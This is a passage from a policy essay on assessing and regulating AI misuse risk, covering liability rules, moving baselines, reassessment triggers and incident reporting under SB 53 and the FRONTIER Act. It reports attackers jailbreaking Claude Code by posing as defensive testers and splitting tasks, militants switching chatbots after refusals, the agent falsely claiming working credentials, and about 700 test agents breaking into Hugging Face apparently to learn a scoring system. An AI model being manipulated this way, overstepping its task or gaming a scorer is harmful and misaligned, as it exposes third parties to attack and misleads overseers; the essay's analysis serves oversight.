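A limit of 0.01 attacks a year would make a poor legal rule even if the estimates were better, because the developer's compliance would depend on how many criminal groups there were. If the police arrested half of the 200 groups, the model would add 0.009 attacks a year with safeguards at 80 per cent, and it would pass. If the number of groups doubled instead, the same model would fail even with safeguards at 90 per cent.

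The law can instead require the developer to meet a standard of safeguard performance, which the developer controls and testers can measure. A public authority would estimate the number of attackers, choose the acceptable number of attacks and calculate the standard from them. In the example, safeguards would have to stop about 89 per cent of assisted attempts. The authority could badly misjudge the number of attackers, but the developer would know what it had to achieve, and the public would know who was responsible for the estimate.

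The other serious objection concerns lost benefits. Suppose the model is worth 5 billion dollars a year to its users. A complete suspension of 19 days would cost them about 260 million dollars, which is more than the 180 million that the model would add in expected harm over a year without any safeguards. The cost would probably be lower because users could switch to another model, and the harm estimate covers only one of many ways to misuse the model. Still, the comparison is a good reason to prefer narrow restrictions, like those on Astra's cyber abilities, to a complete suspension.

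It isn't a good reason to do nothing. The people who benefit are often not the people who suffer an attack, and an average gives little weight to a rare disaster. Duties also cost small companies proportionally more. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors respond by placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers, and one of them, Representative Scott Franklin, argues that this spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Le Pogam instead fears that large companies will write the rules to keep others out. Both could be right, since a company may escape the rules while it is small and find them an obstacle once it grows.

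### Where the developer's duty should end

Nuclear law requires a plant's private guards to defeat the attackers they can reasonably be expected to handle, and makes the government responsible for defending against enemy states. For AI, a reasonable starting point is that a developer's duties should cover what it controls. The developer controls who gets access, what the model answers, how well it monitors user accounts and whether it publishes the model's parameters. It should therefore have to stop the six criminals from getting useful help from the model, and prevent ordinary criminals and dishonest employees from stealing it.

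The state should deal with foreign intelligence services, since no company can match their resources. It should also catch criminals and set rules for barriers elsewhere, such as DNA screening or backup payment systems. Only the state can decide on the public's behalf how many attacks are acceptable.

Under this division, a model is exposed if its developer can't keep out a foreign intelligence service and the state offers no help, even though neither has failed in its duty. The developer still controls whether to create the model. Before training it, the developer should have to tell the government which thieves it can't stop, so that neither assumes the other is dealing with the risk. The government should then have to accept that risk in writing or provide protection.

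The developer would still have some duties for attacks it wasn't required to defeat. It should detect a theft quickly, report it, and give banks and other likely targets the information they need to prepare.

### Making the developer pay

Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but under *strict liability* they need only show that its model caused the harm. Strict liability suits cases where courts can't easily judge whether the precautions were good enough. It also gives the developer a reason to adopt precautions that no regulator has thought of.

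According to InfoCom, Amodei proposes that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, presumably including injury law, but would largely shield licensed verifiers. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a payments processor that lost 2 billion dollars could not sue one.

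Proving that the model caused an attack may be the hardest part. The ten attempts a year produce 0.01 successes without the model and 0.019 with it if the safeguards are 90 per cent effective, so the model accounts for 47 per cent of successful attacks. Civil courts usually require victims to show that the model more likely than not caused the attack. If nobody knew whether the attackers had got past the safeguards, the victims would narrowly lose every case. They would win every case if the safeguards were only 80 per cent effective, because the model would then account for 64 per cent of successes.

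A court could instead make the developer pay a proportionate share of each loss, 47 per cent in one case and 64 per cent in the other. On average, the developer would then pay for exactly the harm its model added. Records of the criminals' requests would help much more than averages, but the developer holds them, so the law should require it to keep them.

Even a developer that loses in court may be unable to pay in full. Suppose, as before, that 99 attacks in 100 cost 1 billion dollars each and the hundredth costs 101 billion, for an average of 2 billion. A developer with assets of 20 billion would pay an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19 billion per attack, or about 60 per cent of the expected loss, even with strict liability and perfect courts. A start-up with assets of 500 million would bear 25 per cent, because it would lose the same 500 million in either kind of attack.

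Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages, which could in theory correct this. If the larger developer had to pay about 1.8 billion dollars for each ordinary attack, its average payment would rise to the full 2 billion. But this works only if ordinary attacks come first. If the first successful attack is the 101 billion dollar one, there will have been no earlier attack for which the developer had to pay punitive damages.

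Compulsory insurance ensures that some money is available for compensation and stops a small company from taking risks whose losses would fall on others. Compensation is still limited, because there is a limit to what insurers can pay.

The liability rules for nuclear power offer a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant must carry private insurance, now about 500 million dollars per site. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute, which brings the total available to roughly 16 billion dollars. Congress decides what to do about any damage above that.

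A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If ten developers each pledged 3 billion dollars, the pool would easily cover the ordinary attack but less than a third of the largest one. Taxpayers and victims would bear the rest. Liability therefore works best for losses that companies can pay, and the largest losses need rules that apply before an attack.

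### Applying the limit

Whether the model passes also depends on how the law treats the uncertainty in the developer's 30 test attacks. If none succeeds, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10 per cent and the model passes. If one succeeds, the upper limit is about 15 per cent, or nearly 0.014 attacks a year, and the model fails. But the best estimate of the failure rate from one success in 30 is 3 per cent, which would pass easily. Any binding risk limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to the best estimate or the upper limit. The upper limit is the better choice here, because the developer can lower it by doing more tests.

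Suppose that the estimates of 90 and 80 per cent already meet this requirement.

| Way of binding | Safeguards stop 90%: passes | Safeguards stop 80%: fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the assessment | Publish the estimate, its range and the reasons for withholding anything | The same, and the developer may still release the model |
| Follow its own plan | Release the model and keep the records | Improve the safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, unless the developer changes the plan first |
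| Meet a government standard | Keep the safeguards working | Reach 89 per cent or restrict access, or face fines |
| Obtain approval | Submit the evidence and wait for permission | Stay off the market until new tests succeed |
| Obey a stop order | Nothing | Probably nothing, unless officials consider 0.018 attacks a year an imminent danger |
| Pay for harm | Expect to pay 18 million dollars a year on average | Expect to pay 36 million dollars a year on average |

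A developer stuck at 80 per cent could also meet the limit by restricting access to the model. If stricter account checks shut out 90 of the 200 groups, and the other 110 were no more dangerous than average, the model would add 0.0099 attacks a year. This could be quicker than improving the filters, and legitimate customers who passed the checks would keep their access.

Publishing the parameters would remove both options. The model would then add 0.09 attacks a year, nine times the limit. A government standard, an approval requirement, or the developer's own plan, if the developer followed it, could prevent that release. A stop order could too, but only if it came before the first download.

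## When the assessment must be redone

In the running example, safeguards that stop 90 per cent of assisted attempts keep the model just under the limit of 0.01 added attacks a year. That result holds for one version of the model, offered to certain users with certain tools, at a time when criminals had no better source of help. Any of these conditions can change within weeks. The NRC took more than five years after the 2001 attacks to publish its new threat rule, which would be far too slow for AI.

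### Which step to go back to

The table shows the earliest step that each kind of event reopens.

| Event | Go back to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable version | Step 4, model tests | The old uplift figures describe a weaker model |
| New tools, or longer work without supervision | Step 2, scenarios | The model may now do work that the scenario gave to people |
| A new trusted-access programme | Step 3, harm estimate | Different people can reach the model, with looser safeguards |
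| A published way round a safeguard | Step 5, safeguard tests | Groups that used to fail may now get through |
| Theft of the parameters | Step 3, harm estimate | The thieves face no account checks, filters or monitoring |
| A serious attack or attempt | Step 2, scenarios | The attackers may have used a route that nobody wrote down |
| A rival's release | Step 4, model tests | The baseline may have changed |

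The assessor must then check the later steps too, but can often keep the earlier work. Suppose somebody publishes a way to bypass the model's filters. The developer can repeat its 30 staged attacks with the new method and keep the existing scenarios and uplift tests. If half of the staged attacks now succeed, the model adds about 0.045 real attacks a year, more than four times the limit, and the developer has to fix the filters or restrict access.

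Developers need to rethink more of the assessment when an update lets the model work on its own for longer. If the model can work overnight without instructions, the six criminals could attack several companies at once, so both the number of attempts and their chance of success may rise. The update could also bring their attack under SB 53, because they would no longer be supervising the model.

Some tests are much quicker to repeat than others. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio explains that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology usually requires "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". The novices in Hong's trial worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, about as long as the gap between Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would release models far less often.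 It can instead run the quicker tests and apply the "cannot rule out" rule to the new version.

### What the rules treat as a trigger

SB 53 uses both dates and events as triggers. Under *California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. It must also publish a report, with summaries of its risk assessments, whenever it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer's own framework describes which modifications are substantial, so a company could add a powerful tool and decide the change was too small to count.

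Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, developers would no longer decide entirely for themselves when to redo an assessment. The bill's examples of a substantial modification include a new feature, a new way for users to fine-tune the model, and publication of the model's parameters. But a change counts only if it "necessitates" a risk assessment, which is circular. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill also depends on the term "substantial modification", since developers would have to resubmit a model to the National Security Agency after one, MeriTalk reports.

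The FRONTIER Act has a better mechanism for the largest developers, under which a licensed verifier would report at least every six months. If the verifier concluded from new information, new abilities or changes to the model that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department and the developer. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

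Some company policies have tied reassessment to measures of progress instead of dates. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR surveyed in 2025 called for a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for reassessment after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies, but the idea remains useful because a model can become more dangerous without a new release, as people learn to get more out of it.

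None of these rules expressly requires a new assessment when a rival releases a model. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act might treat such a release as new information, but the bill would not require it to.

### The moving baseline

Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that raises the criminals' chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The model under assessment still gives them a 1 per cent chance if nothing stops them from using it. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks changes as follows.

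| Successful attacks a year | Before the rival's release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Without this model | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| With this model, unguarded | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added by this model, unguarded | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| With this model, safeguards at 90% | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| Added by this model, safeguards at 90% | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Added by this model, safeguards at 80% | 0.018 | 0.01 |

Without safeguards, the model adds less than before, although the total with it is still 0.1. With safeguards at 90 per cent, the total is almost three times what it was before, while the model's own contribution has fallen by nearly half.

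A limit of 0.01 added attacks a year therefore becomes easier to meet. Safeguards that stop 80 per cent of attempts now just meet it, though they failed before. If another open-weight model raised the criminals' chance to 0.9 per cent, the developer could remove its safeguards completely and still meet the limit, adding only 0.01 attacks a year. The public would by then face at least 0.09 attacks a year, nine times as many as at the start.

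If two developers published equally capable open-weight models in the same week, each could excuse its release by saying that its model added nothing to what the other's already offered, even though together the two models might have added 0.09 attacks a year.

A limit on total risk would not loosen in this way. Suppose the law allowed at most 0.02 successful attacks a year from all sources. Before the rival's release, the total with the guarded model was 0.019, so the model would have passed. After the release, the total would be 0.05 even without the guarded model, so its developer could not meet the limit. Withdrawing the model would prevent only 0.005 attacks a year and would take it away from legitimate users.

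A total limit therefore makes more sense as a duty on the government, which can help payment companies strengthen their defences, pursue the criminals or restrict further releases. A fixed baseline seems better for the developer, which could then no longer use somebody else's carelessness as a reason to weaken its safeguards. If the assessor kept comparing the model with the original 0.1 per cent, the safeguards would still have to stop about 89 per cent of assisted attempts. That comparison would overstate how many attacks withdrawing the model could prevent, so the assessor should also report the figure measured against the moving baseline.

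SB 53 and Meta's net-new test already exclude rival models from the baseline to some extent, but the FRONTIER Act's wording could allow them.

How often the baseline needs checking depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Stephen Casper's later estimate was about six months. Epoch measured general ability, so the lag for a particular kind of misuse could be longer or shorter. But if three months is roughly right, an assessor who reviewed the baseline once a year could be using an outdated one for nine months of the year. A three-month lag, rather than the six months assumed earlier, would also halve the benefit of withholding the parameters.

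### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Real misuse can show that a scenario was wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

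Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The operators split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. The model sometimes made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained login details that didn't work, or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

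Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic. The basic account is believable because the company had the records of what its model did and was admitting that its safeguards had failed for a time. But security researchers complained that it published too little technical detail for others to check its claims. Outsiders can't confirm the 80 to 90 per cent figure or the link to China, and Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful.

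An assessor should still change the scenarios. The campaign fell between a closely supervised attack and one that a model ran alone, so a list with only those two types would not have covered it. It is also unclear whether a few human decisions amount to "meaningful human oversight" under SB 53.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The evidence on terrorists comes instead from the 57 interviews with former Boko Haram members mentioned earlier. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted them face to face in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she found that both main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. The use was organised, and one former fighter described foreign trainers demonstrating a tool on a big screen, according to AFP's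 *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

The militants already had the internet and experienced commanders. Juelich told AFP that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. This is a claim about uplift, but the interviews can't establish how large the uplift was, because former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and nobody compared attacks planned with a chatbot to similar attacks planned without one. The study is much better evidence that the group adopted chatbots than that chatbots made its attacks deadlier.

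The evidence is also somewhat old. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says most of the AI use described took place in 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then.

ASIS International reports that militants switched between AI tools, trying another model when one refused. Suppose three models each independently refuse a dangerous request nine times in ten. Someone who asks all three will get an answer from at least one of them about 27 per cent of the time. Testing the safeguards on a single model can't measure this combined risk, so the scenario should specify which other models the attackers can use.

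Other groups seem to cooperate in similar ways. Staff at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that they had seen extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Several attackers may therefore use one account, which makes bans and estimates of user numbers less reliable.

By contrast, Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* reports that criminals were trying AI but lacked the technical skill to get much from it. The finding comes from researchers at three British universities, who analysed more than 100 million posts on underground forums. Forum posts probably under-represent the most capable criminals, who have good reasons to keep quiet. Still, the study is a reason not to raise every estimate after one alarming case. In the running example, it supports estimating a larger uplift for groups with a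 competent programmer than for those without one.

### Reporting incidents

Assessors can't learn from an attack until they hear about it. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, both require developers to report a "critical safety incident" but define the term differently. The table compares the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
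|---|---|---|
| Theft of the parameters, or unauthorised access to them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls | If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke it | The same |
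| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |

The injury condition in SB 53 is a serious weakness. If thieves copied the model's parameters and passed them to all 200 groups, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was injured. By then no one could recover the copies. The EU's code of practice gives its signatories five days to report such a theft.

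Both American texts also leave out events that an assessor would want to know about. Neither lists the publication of a method for bypassing a safeguard. California would probably not require a report of the six criminals' attack either, because the attack falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

California requires developers to report only basic information: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, according to the section on Counsel Stack. Developers don't have to name the safeguard that failed. The state can pass reports to other public bodies, but its regular publication will be a yearly summary, starting in 2027, that removes names and combines cases, so another developer with the same weakness might learn of it too late. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department ask for more detail, and the version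 that Representative Trahan is preparing would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues.

### An attack without a human attacker

Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test that prompted models to "pursue advanced exploitation". METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

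A scenario list written around human attackers would have missed this incident. Nobody opened a false account or wanted a ransom, and safeguards on public access were irrelevant because the model was unreleased. The incident was not strictly misuse, since no person meant to attack Hugging Face, but people who steal a model or abuse internal access could direct the same abilities at a target of their choice. The assessor should therefore add scenarios that begin inside the developer. The assessor should also reconsider the size of every attacking group, because six criminals with one competent programmer are a different threat if they can also run hundreds of agents.

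The reporting rules would treat the break-in inconsistently. It caused no known injuries, so SB 53's loss-of-control clause would not apply. The FRONTIER Act probably would cover it, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably exclude it for two reasons. That bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and it leaves out incidents during structured testing.
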